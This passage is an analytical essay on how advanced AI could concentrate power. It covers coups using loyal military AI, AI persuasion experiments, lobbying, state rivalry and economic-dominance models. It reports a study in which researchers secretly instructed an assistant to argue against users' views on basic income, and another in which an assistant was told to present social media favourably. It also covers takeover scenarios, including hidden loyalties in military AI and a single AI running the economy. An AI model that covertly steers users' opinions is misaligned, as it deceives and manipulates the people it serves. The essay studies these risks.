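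Plotters might also have much better AI than anyone who could stop them. Companies already use some models without releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. They would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff, while the government might have only the older public version. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds that a group with a large lead in hacking could take over or disable another country's military AI.

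The profile also gives reasons for doubt. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and few democracies become full dictatorships. Armies may insist on safeguards before they deploy autonomous weapons. Plotters may not dare to use an AI if they aren't sure it will obey them. Even a successful coup would give them control of only one government, and no government today makes all the important decisions about the world's future.

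### How soon a coup could happen

Once an army has installed the AI, a coup takes perhaps months to plan and days to carry out, while market replacement can take more than a decade even when growth gaps are very large. But this comparison leaves out the time needed to buy, test and install military AI. That could take years, and firms would be replacing workers during those years too.

The better argument for an early coup is that it needs much less automation. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2116. The economic argument requires AI to replace most workers, though not necessarily all, whereas a coup requires AI to replace only the people who could stop it. Troops and police make up less than 2% of the American workforce, and the plotters might not have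 to replace all of them. In some past coups, a few battalions succeeded by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

However, soldiers do physical work. If robots lag well behind software, AI could replace accountants long before it could hold a parliament building.

### What AI persuasion can do

Researchers have run many experiments on propaganda, which they can't do with coups. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

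| | Average setup | Most persuasive setup |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift in opinion, people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of those claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

These are large effects for nine minutes of text. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it wrong. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

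Whether AI persuasion concentrates power depends on who has the most persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times more computing power for training would add only about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. So political parties with modest budgets could have persuasive chatbots too. If opposing parties had equally good ones, much of the effect would cancel out, just as market shares don't change when every firm adopts the same technology.

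AI already seems to be better than people at political persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), AI models moved opinions by an average of 0.203 points on the scale used, compared with 0.135 for human persuasion. But voters are harder to move on politicians they already know well. In an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, Kamala Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

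A change of opinion matters more if people act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who already had. This suggests AI may help mobilise a movement's existing supporters, although signing a petition is much easier than marching or striking.

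### Persuasion outside surveys

All of these experiments recruited people to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used the ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

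Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the participants had voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1% of the vote and the open conversation 21%. The 1% shift is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The main problem was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted participants had seen the assistant mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the app, but the proportion still reached only 60%. Low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap, because a passing remark also seems to be much weaker than a full argument. If the instructions affected only the people who saw a mention, the effect on them was about 0.034/0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is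 less than a sixth of the effect of an open conversation.

By the same calculation, if only one voter in 20 had the persuasive conversation, the overall vote would move by about one percentage point (21/20). That could decide a close election, but reaching that many voters secretly would be hard, and the other side could respond.

The experiment is a limited test of propaganda by a powerful AI company. Eight weeks is short, most people have no strong view on basic income, and the assistant could raise it at most once per conversation. A company that also controlled people's news and search results would have many more chances. In a smaller test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. That moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Subtle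 bias can therefore work when people ask about the subject themselves, and they might well do so more often if they came to rely on AI for political advice.

Real influence campaigns have had similarly uneven results. In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation that had used ChatGPT and whose claims spread far enough to draw official denials. An Iranian operation also used ChatGPT, but its social media comments drew little attention. The denials show that officials noticed the Russian claims, but not that the public believed them. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects, and the most successful ones may be harder to find. Still, the Iranian case fits the experiment by Velez and colleagues, because AI made the comments easier to write but didn't get many people to read them.

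### Lobbying and election money

Lobbyists have an easier task than propagandists, because they need to persuade only a few hundred legislators and officials, whose jobs include listening to arguments about policy. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could run a separate campaign for each member of Congress, offering money and expert help with re-election. Nobody knows yet how well this would work. For now, AI companies and their investors mostly lobby in the ordinary way.

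OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Election spending was much larger. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It is a group of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

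The industry's lobbying against AI regulation has had mixed results so far. Many in the industry wanted a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. California and New York then passed laws on frontier AI safety. But New York's governor agreed to sign that state's law only after changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. We can't tell how much the industry's spending contributed to these successes, since Trump and many legislators already opposed regulation, and worries about competition with China also helped the industry's case.

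Lobbying is the earliest of the commenter's three routes, because it is already happening, but it is the hardest to separate from markets. AI companies and their investors pay for it with money they made, or expect to make, from AI, and looser rules would help them make more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company or country could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance by using its influence to shape regulation while it is ahead.

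### Would a coup succeed if people still had jobs?

The *Intelligence Curse* co-author replied that coups and lobbying become much easier as people lose their economic role. On this view, the commenter had identified the immediate threat but overlooked the economic change that makes it possible.

A German coup in March 1920 supports this reply. Right-wing troops occupied Berlin and the elected government fled. Workers responded with a general strike that stopped trains, electricity and water, and many civil servants refused to cooperate. The plotters controlled the streets but couldn't run the country, and the coup collapsed within a week. If AI had run the trains and ministries and obeyed the plotters, the strike would have achieved very little.

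The example also shows how a coup could come first. Plotters who controlled the AI in the ministries and power stations wouldn't need AI to have replaced workers elsewhere. They could probably outlast a strike by shop assistants and lawyers. So the co-author's point depends more on whether people still do the jobs a country can't go without for a week than on how many people still have jobs.

The commenter still thought that fast progress, crises and planning would help the political routes at least as much as markets. This seems right about crises, when leaders often gain emergency powers and armies buy weapons quickly. It is less clear about planning, since people guarding against a coup could also use AI. If everything speeds up equally, events happen in the same order, so neither side can settle the question just by showing that its own route would get faster.

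The commenter then described two sensible strategies. We could accept the risks to society and concentrate on aligning AI, or work on the social risks most likely to be fatal. The commenter thought the loss of economic power should not come first in either case. But if the co-author is right, keeping people in essential jobs would help prevent coups, though it would be a slow and expensive way to do so. Checking military AI for hidden loyalties should cost far less than preserving millions of jobs, so the commenter may be right about priorities even if people's loss of economic power does make coups easier.

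### Rivals or stages

Hadshar helped write the report on coups but doesn't treat them as separate from economic change. 80,000 Hours describes three processes that could concentrate power: seizures of power, economic forces, and a decline in people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. Each can strengthen the others. Rich people can buy political influence, people who seize a government can enrich themselves, and a confused public can't stop either group. The experts Hadshar consulted disagreed about which process matters most.

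Power could also become concentrated without anything that looks like a coup. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a future in which America still holds elections and people vote for whoever offers them the most. They are content because they are getting richer, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone believes. It would be hard to say whether markets or politics had caused this, or when it happened.

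We can make the question more precise by asking whether a seizure of power would have failed if people had kept their economic role. If it would have, as in Berlin, then economic decline and the coup are stages of one process. If the plotters would have won anyway, the coup is a separate route that happened first. A company executive with a secretly loyal army might win even if people kept their economic role, but a president who gradually weakens the courts while relying on taxes from AI companies probably needs people to have lost it.

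Past coups could provide some evidence. If citizens' economic role matters, coups should fail more often where the plotters depend on local workers than where they can live on oil or foreign aid, after allowing for differences in wealth and army strength. Researchers could also watch what happens first as AI spreads. If the co-author is right, governments will start to ignore voters after wages and tax revenue from work have fallen. If the commenter is right, attempts to seize power will follow the automation of armies and ministries, even in countries where most people still have good jobs. This evidence would be more useful before the first AI-enabled coup than after it, because there might be little chance to study another if the first happened in the country with the most advanced AI.

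In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar lists the relative importance of these threats among the things we most need to understand, partly because people often work on remedies that help with only one of them. Making companies and governments disclose who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, might help with several. It could reveal a small group with private access to the best models, whether the group meant to take over the government or only to buy influence over it. Governments could require disclosure without deciding whether the commenter or the co-author was right, but a government that feared falling behind a foreign rival might prefer to keep its own AI secret.

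## Does rivalry between states force economic logic on politics?

Hiding AI from a foreign rival is a political choice, but a government makes it because it fears losing a competition. In 2015 Allan Dafoe, the political scientist whose work Assadi drew on, developed a general theory of such pressures, which he called military–economic adaptationism. In his theory, any group may ignore a new technology or use it however it likes, but if one group uses it in a way that brings wealth or military strength, the others eventually have to copy that group or lose resources to it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, added to the old saying that technology merely opens a door: "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

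Dafoe was arguing with sociologists and historians known as constructivists, who study how particular inventions came about. They find competing visions and many dead ends, and conclude that the design of the bicycle, for instance, wasn't inevitable. Dafoe accepts much of this but thinks it can't explain large patterns. After the Second World War, for example, the German and Japanese economies returned to roughly their pre-war growth paths within a decade.

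The theory's most important condition is therefore scale. A religious community can refuse tractors for generations, but it is much harder to imagine a continent of rival states refusing industry for two centuries. The mechanism also requires that rivals can reach each other, and that the advantage is large enough to affect who wins and lasts long enough to spread.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that in crises a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few people, and gave this as a reason for advising DeepMind's leaders from inside the company. His claim fits the theory if those people only affect when a competitive practice wins, or which of several equally competitive practices wins, but the theory would no longer apply if they could end the rivalry.

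The theory is hard to test because it sets no time by which an uncompetitive state must lose. If a state keeps an uncompetitive practice for 50 years, a critic can call this a counterexample, but a defender can answer that the state hasn't lost yet. To make progress, we need evidence about how quickly states lose and which traits make them lose.

### Competition and how states treat people

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the theory to what happens inside states in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). "Anarchy" here means that no authority above states can settle their disputes. Kulveit and colleagues summarize the article as arguing that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. Under such pressure, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

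So a useful invention can make people worse off by helping internally unequal states compete. Suppose a new irrigation system raises harvests by half but works only if one official controls all the water. A kingdom with a strong ruler adopts it and feeds a larger army. Neighbouring leagues of free villages must then accept a similar ruler or risk conquest. Harvests rise everywhere, but most people end up less free.

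The villages might keep their freedom for decades if nobody attacked them, then lose it within a few years in the first major war. So a long peace is weak evidence that the pressure has gone away, for the same reason that inefficient firms can look healthy until a recession.

Competition can also help people. If educated citizens with secure rights make a state richer and better at fighting, rulers who treat people badly will fall behind. The effect depends on which kind of state the technology of the time favours.

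### How territorial states beat the city-leagues

Europe had several kinds of state in 1300. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, compares three that all tried to profit from growing long-distance trade. Territorial states, such as France, had a ruler who claimed final authority within fixed borders. City-states, such as Venice, had borders but often no clear hierarchy inside them. City-leagues, such as the Hanseatic League of northern trading towns, had neither borders nor a clear hierarchy. The cities did very well at first, but by about 1650 territorial states had largely displaced both other forms.

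Spruyt thinks that territorial states won partly because their rulers could stop members from free riding, or enjoying a common benefit without paying for it. Suppose ten towns share a fleet, and each gains 2 for every 10 that any town spends on it. Together they gain 20, but the town that pays gets back only 2, so each would rather let the others pay. A king could tax all ten to fund the fleet. Kings could also gradually standardise coins, weights and measures, which made trade cheaper and left more money for war.

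Kings could also make more credible promises. When a league signed a treaty, the other side might not know whether the league's negotiators spoke for every town or could make the towns comply. Rulers of territorial states therefore preferred to deal with other territorial states. Because of this, some people and towns switched their allegiance to a king, and others copied how kings governed.

This is good evidence that selection can change the basic form of the state, through both replacement and copying. But the change took about 350 years, and the Venetian republic survived until 1797. Territorial states won partly by producing more and partly because other states found them easier to deal with, much as people adopt a common telephone standard so they can connect with each other. Spruyt warns against assuming that an institution arose because of the functions it now performs, and doesn't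 suggest that the territorial state was the best possible arrangement.

### Rivalry and new technology

Selection among states could be faster when they only have to adopt a machine. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, so their growth depends heavily on whether governments let it in, but existing industries often lobby to keep it out. By one estimate, such lobbying accounts for half of the variation in how widely countries use new technologies.

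Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), argue that foreign threats help governments overcome this resistance. In 1931, Stalin justified rapid industrialisation by saying that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." Milner and Solstad expect such fears to be stronger when several states of similar strength compete than when one or two hold most of the world's power.

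They tested this with records of 20 major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. Countries did adopt technology faster when power was less concentrated. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, and government policies to promote technology were related to worries about foreign competition.

The data include more than 90,000 observations, but they are weaker evidence about world power than that number suggests. The concentration of world power has only one value a year, so two centuries provide about 200 values, and those from neighbouring years are very similar. Anything else that changed worldwide at the same time, such as trade or the spread of scientific education, could explain part of the result. Still, the finding fits what leaders like Stalin said they were doing. It also suggests a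 limit to Dafoe's theory, since the pressure to adopt would weaken if one state outgrew all the others.

Workers or professions might persuade a government to restrict AI automation, but the government might then lift the restriction out of fear of a rival. Competition between states would then affect politics years before any country had lost a war or much of its share of the world economy.

### Do states centralise because of war?

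Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems*, question the common account that war made European states centralise because rulers needed taxes to pay for armies. In their model, an empire can let the local rulers of a weaker territory collect money and send tribute, or it can rule directly through its own officials. Direct rule is more reliable, since local rulers may keep some of the tribute, but it has a large fixed cost, while tribute costs little to arrange.

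Let D be the territory's resources, t the share the empire can demand, m the fraction of the tribute that arrives, and d the cost of officials, roads and garrisons. The empire gets m × t × D from tribute and t × D − d from direct rule, so direct rule pays if

(1 − m) × t × D > d.

If D is 100, t is 50% and m is 70%, the left side is 15. The empire will rule directly if doing so costs less than 15. Better roads and telegraphs reduce d, and economic growth raises D. Either can make direct rule worthwhile even without a foreign rival, because rulers want more revenue.

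Butcher and Griffiths compare the Oyo Empire in West Africa with Mysore in southern India around 1800, when both faced growing competition from other states. Oyo, where travel and communication were difficult, kept relying on tribute. In southern India, where the economy was more developed and states were in closer contact, rulers replaced middlemen with tax collectors who answered to the capital. So competition seems to speed up centralisation only where direct rule already makes sense.

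Two cases can illustrate this idea but can't establish it. Military power also remains important in the model, because the share the empire can demand depends on its chance of winning a war against the territory. If better weapons raised t from 50% to 80%, the left side would rise from 15 to 24. But the result weakens the claim that rivalry between states is what drives political change, since a technology can concentrate power simply because rulers find it useful against their own subjects.

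AI could greatly reduce d by doing the work of tax inspectors, censors and informers. Governments might then centralise power even without foreign threats, so a treaty ending rivalry between states wouldn't prevent it.

### Inefficient states that survive

Conquest used to remove states fairly often. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) points out that about half of the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist. Since 1945, however, few states have been destroyed by force. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted.

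Even before 1945, conquest was a poor test of efficiency because a state's survival depended partly on its location. Good government may help a buffer state, which lies between two rivals, but it can't change where the state is. Fazal found that buffer states were the most likely to die.

Today an extremely inefficient state can survive. Average income in South Korea is more than 20 times that in North Korea, yet the North has outlasted many predictions of its collapse. It has nuclear weapons and support from China, so it doesn't need a productive economy to deter an invasion.

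Outside support can even help keep a state weak. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) models a country whose rival elites could unite under one government or keep their own territories. Suppose uniting would raise the country's output by 20, and each of two elites would get a fifth of that gain, or 4. If each would lose the 6 it now makes from controlling its own roads and customs posts, both will refuse to unite, and the country as a whole loses. Division then makes it harder to build a capable government later. International recognition and foreign aid can prolong the division, much as Japanese banks kept zombie firms in business.

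These examples show that selection by replacement among states is now weak. States may still face selection pressure, because a state can change its institutions without being replaced. China began to introduce markets in 1978 without being conquered, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without losing a war to its main rival. Both had other reasons to change, but leaders in both countries knew how far their economies had fallen behind. Copying successful firms can change an industry much more than the failure of bad ones does, and the same could be true of states.

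The pressure therefore seems strongest on governments that want influence abroad or think an attack is possible. It is weaker on governments whose survival depends on nuclear weapons, aid or the norm against conquest, but that norm could disappear. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a major power might still try to conquer a large neighbour. If other states stopped resisting such attempts, inefficient states would face a much greater risk of conquest.

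### Weapons and democracy

Whether competition favours democracy may depend on how states fight. According to a common explanation of how democracy arose in Western Europe, rulers needed mass armies because muskets were easy to use and worked best in large numbers. To get the taxes and recruits for these armies, rulers had to offer representation. Later, the threat of revolution helped to extend the vote.

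Hariri and Wingender, in *The Perils of Modern Arms*, argue that later weapons broke this link. A tank or aircraft costs far more than a musket, but it causes more destruction per soldier and per dollar. Governments can therefore fight with smaller armies, have less need to bargain with their citizens, and can suppress a revolt more cheaply.

Western European countries developed these weapons as their economies modernised, so citizens gained wealth and political influence while rulers gained firepower. Elsewhere, governments often imported the weapons long before the rest of the economy caught up. Hariri and Wingender call this a coercive imbalance. They recorded when each country adopted 29 military technologies, going back to the early 19th century.

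Among autocracies with similar income per person, those with more advanced weapons than the median were half as likely to become democratic. Suppose an ordinary autocracy has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy each year and a better-armed one has a 1% chance. Over 50 years, the ordinary autocracy has a 64% chance of becoming a democracy at least once, and the better-armed one has a 39% chance.

Protest movements show the same pattern. Resistance to the government made democratisation significantly more likely, but only in countries whose weapons were not ahead of their economic development. Causation could run the other way, because autocrats who expect to resist reform may buy more weapons. Hariri and Wingender say their evidence points to weapons as a cause. But a foreign patron that supplies weapons often supplies money and diplomatic support too, and the effects of each are difficult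 to separate.

Countries with a coercive imbalance also had more corrupt and less competent bureaucracies. This is some evidence against the idea that military competition makes states efficient. A ruler who can buy tanks for security has less need to build a government that can count and tax its people.

### Would AI remove the reason to share power?

AI could take this process further by replacing both soldiers and workers. Tanks made mass armies less useful, but modern economies still needed educated people, so a state that neglected its citizens lost output.

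Suppose educating everyone costs 5% of a country's output and makes human work 30% more productive. If people do all the work, the country gains 25% overall. If AI does nine tenths of the work, education adds only 3% to output and still costs 5%, so the country loses 2%. A government that cared only about competing with other states would close some of its schools. *Anarchy as Architect* warns about this sort of change, in which a useful technology starts to favour a less equal kind of state.

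But a one-off loss of 2% wouldn't force anyone to close schools. A rich country could bear it forever without becoming noticeably easier to conquer. AI could remove the competitive reward for treating people well, which would be enough to endanger people whose rulers never cared about them. A democracy that wanted to look after its citizens would be forced to stop only if AI created a large competitive penalty for doing so.

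Restricting AI could carry a much larger penalty. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up AI's economic benefits to protect human influence, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have the least power. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One restricts AI and grows by 3% a year, while the other grows by 8% and spends 3% of its output on its armed forces. The table shows what share of its output the first country would have to spend to match the second's military spending.

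| Years | Size of the faster economy relative to the slower | Military share needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 20 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 40 | 6.7 | 20% |

The United States spent about 10% or more of its output on defence for most of the 1950s, so the slower country could probably keep up for 20 years. After 40 years, it would need allies, nuclear weapons or a change of policy. This suggests that a country could resist economic pressure for a few decades, but not that it could resist indefinitely. If the gap were 20 points instead of 5, it would have much less time.

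The calculation assumes that money buys the same military strength in both countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats AI as a possible source of both economic competitiveness and military dominance. If the most effective weapons required advanced AI, a country without it couldn't compensate by buying more tanks. A country could try to restrict AI in civilian jobs while allowing it in the army, but that would give up the protection that comes from having human soldiers who can refuse orders.

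Governments may also give in to pressure that is weaker than they think. In a Bennett School anthology (2026), the war historian Lawrence Freedman describes how domestic pressures can push states to compete as much as real strategic needs do. In 1960, for example, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was well ahead. AI companies that want looser rules have a reason to exaggerate a rival country's lead.

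A government could guard against this by checking how quickly its rivals were actually gaining wealth and military strength. That would work fairly well if the gap grew by a few percentage points a year, but if AI gave one country a decisive weapon within months, it might be too late to respond by the time the evidence was clear.

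## Could one power end the competition and fix the result?

A country with a decisive weapon could also end the rivalry. If it could stop all other states from arming, it would no longer have to match their growth or copy their institutions. It could ban AI from most jobs for centuries, because no rival could take advantage of the ban. A dominant power, which some writers call a singleton, is a state, company, alliance or AI system that no rival can challenge.

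Competition could create a dominant power, for example if one country outgrew all the others, but that power's choices would then matter more than competition. Under Assadi's definition, the resulting future could be either chosen or evolutionary. It would be chosen if a country that was already powerful won and then did what it had always wanted. It would be evolutionary if the struggle had first turned the winner into a kind of country that almost nobody wanted, even though a single government was now in charge.

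### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the leading AI country could end up producing more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. The argument depends on whether large economies would grow faster than small ones.

Countries that grow at equal rates keep their shares, just as firms do. If country A produces 60 units a year, country B produces 40 and both grow at 5% a year, A still produces 60% of the total a century later.

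Growth would speed up, however, under the feedback loop that Davidson described in 2021, in which output pays for more AI workers. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t),

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. At any moment, the country's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. If k is 0.001, A starts by growing at 6% a year and B at 4%.

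| Years | A's output | B's output | A's share | A's yearly growth rate, compounded continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 15% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 150% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% | 1,500% |

By the last row, A's economy doubles every 17 days. The equation gives infinite output soon afterwards, so it must stop being accurate before then. Davidson thinks economies could eventually double in weeks, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

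In this example, B follows the same path as A, about eight years behind. The delay never changes, but A's lead grows because each eight-year period brings more growth than the last. If A's growth stopped at some physical limit, B would reach the same limit about eight years later and the two would be equal, so even a 99% share could be temporary.

### Trade

The equation treats each country as if it grew on its own, but if countries trade freely, the size of the trading group matters more. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country got the technology at once, the others could form a group three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could leave the rest behind.

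The United States might come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. Davidson says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The US share is already a quarter and can't rise eightfold, so the comparison makes sense only if US output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, which would bring its share to 73% (200/275). But Britain started from a tiny share and never came close to half of world output, so its rise is weak evidence that any country could. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

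A bloc that stopped trading would also lose things it can't make. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and an American replacement would take years to develop. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, which leaves the leader's share of world output unchanged. An economy that doubles every 30 years would take about 48 years to recover, while one that doubles every year would take about 19 months. A fast-growing leader could therefore threaten to stop trading and demand better terms. However, the example assumes that the break hurts everyone equally, which is far from certain because most of the world's factories are outside the United States.

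### Copying

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader fairly convincing. A leader has to invent new technology, whereas followers can buy it, take it apart or read about it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the 20th century by adopting existing technology. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 likewise built on training techniques that US companies had developed.

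The leader's own companies would help its rivals catch up. AI systems in California might design an excellent robot, but most of the workers, factories and raw materials needed to build it are in other countries. A German manufacturer would pay for the AI's instructions and build the robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German firm might keep most of the profit.

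The leader would therefore have to make a deliberate effort to outgrow the world. Its government would have to block many profitable sales, making the country poorer in the short run to raise its later share of the world economy. Davidson doubts that the United States is currently coordinated enough to do this. A small group that had seized power might do it, or the United States and its allies might use this strategy against authoritarian countries by extending their existing export controls on AI chips.

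Without government intervention, competition between firms would spread the technology and make dominance by one country less likely. A country would outgrow the rest only if its government overrode the market, so its dominance would result partly from politics.

Copying protects followers only if they can do it quickly, though. If the leader's technology improved 100 times faster than technology does today, and a rival needed a year to copy each product, the rival would always be a century of today's progress behind. To keep up, it would need AI nearly as good as the leader's, which it might be able to buy if the leader's companies were free to sell it.

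### Could a single company do it?

A company is better coordinated than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals. Davidson considers a company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of capital (machines and buildings), while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. If its capital doubled only once a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion by then.

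Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reached human level. According to an edit to the essay, faster doubling now looks more plausible because the company might first have an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises the possibility that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build human-level AI could become a de facto world government. But the company would have to keep its monopoly while its government watched it acquire enormous industrial power, which Davidson considers plausible but unlikely.

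### Dai's argument about size

No company today has grown until it runs the whole economy, even though large firms can spread their fixed costs over more customers. One reason is that people inside a large firm want different things. Managers hide bad news and departments protect their budgets, so the firm gets harder to run as it grows.

Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI could remove much of this cost. Copies of one AI system would share the same goals, so they could ask each other for information and trust the answers. Suppose a factory can make a part for $10 and another firm would pay up to $12 for it. A monopolist that doesn't know the buyer's limit might charge $15, and the sale wouldn't happen. If copies of one AI ran both businesses, they would make the part and gain $2. Dai therefore expects AI-run monopolies in different industries to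 merge, and thinks the most efficient economy might be one controlled by a single AI.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but raised two problems in the comments. Shah said that the plans of large companies, in his experience, were too complicated for any one person to understand, and that sharing the same goals wouldn't fix this. Dai answered that a company's divisions could run as separate businesses, with the centre stepping in only when coordination helped. Shah also expected antitrust law to keep stopping companies from becoming too powerful. Dai thought countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies make their economies less competitive, so countries would be under pressure to allow giant companies if those became the efficient ones. Dai then conceded that voters would still fear concentrated power.

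Even if one country centralised its economy and grew faster, the others might not have to follow. Dai recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. Since it never did, Dai admitted that the example was also a warning about using theory to predict the future.

Shah asked what would make less efficient countries vanish if nobody attacked them. Dai agreed that such countries would survive, but expected them to control a shrinking share of resources and to lose bargaining power. Shah replied that this wasn't much like natural selection, because governments would feel no pressure to centralise unless they thought and cared about the very long run. Dai then named more immediate pressures, including war and leaders' desire for power and prestige.

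Whether survival is enough depends on what we want to know about the future. If an inefficient country keeps its territory, its people might live as they choose for a very long time. But if its rivals control 99.9% of all resources, its choices will hardly affect the future as a whole.

### A model of two rival blocs

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, which turned out to be the main difficulty. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, includes copying in a model of a leading bloc and a following one. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

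When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations describe the competition:

yearly change in x = a·x + β·z

yearly change in z = ρ·x + b·z

Here x is the gap in AI quality and z is the gap in AI use, both measured as logarithms of the leader's advantage. The numbers a and b are negative if copying and imitation tend to close the gaps. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. If a and b are both negative, the blocs converge when

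a × b > β × ρ.

For example, suppose both gaps equal 1, so the leader is about 2.7 times ahead, and copying removes 0.2 from each gap per year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, feedback adds 0.1 to each gap per year, so the gaps shrink. If they are both 0.3, the gaps grow, even though the follower copies just as fast.

If a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion. In the equations above, the gaps then grow however small β and ρ are.

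A shortage of chips or electricity would slow the leader by limiting how widely it could use its AI. But the leader could spend its higher income on more chips and power stations, which would let it use more AI and earn still more. The follower would have less money to deal with the same shortage, so the shortage could end up protecting the leader.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years. About 21% of the runs converged. In 51%, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. This share ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the remaining 28%, the gap was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

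To get 100 times richer in 20 years from an equal start, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

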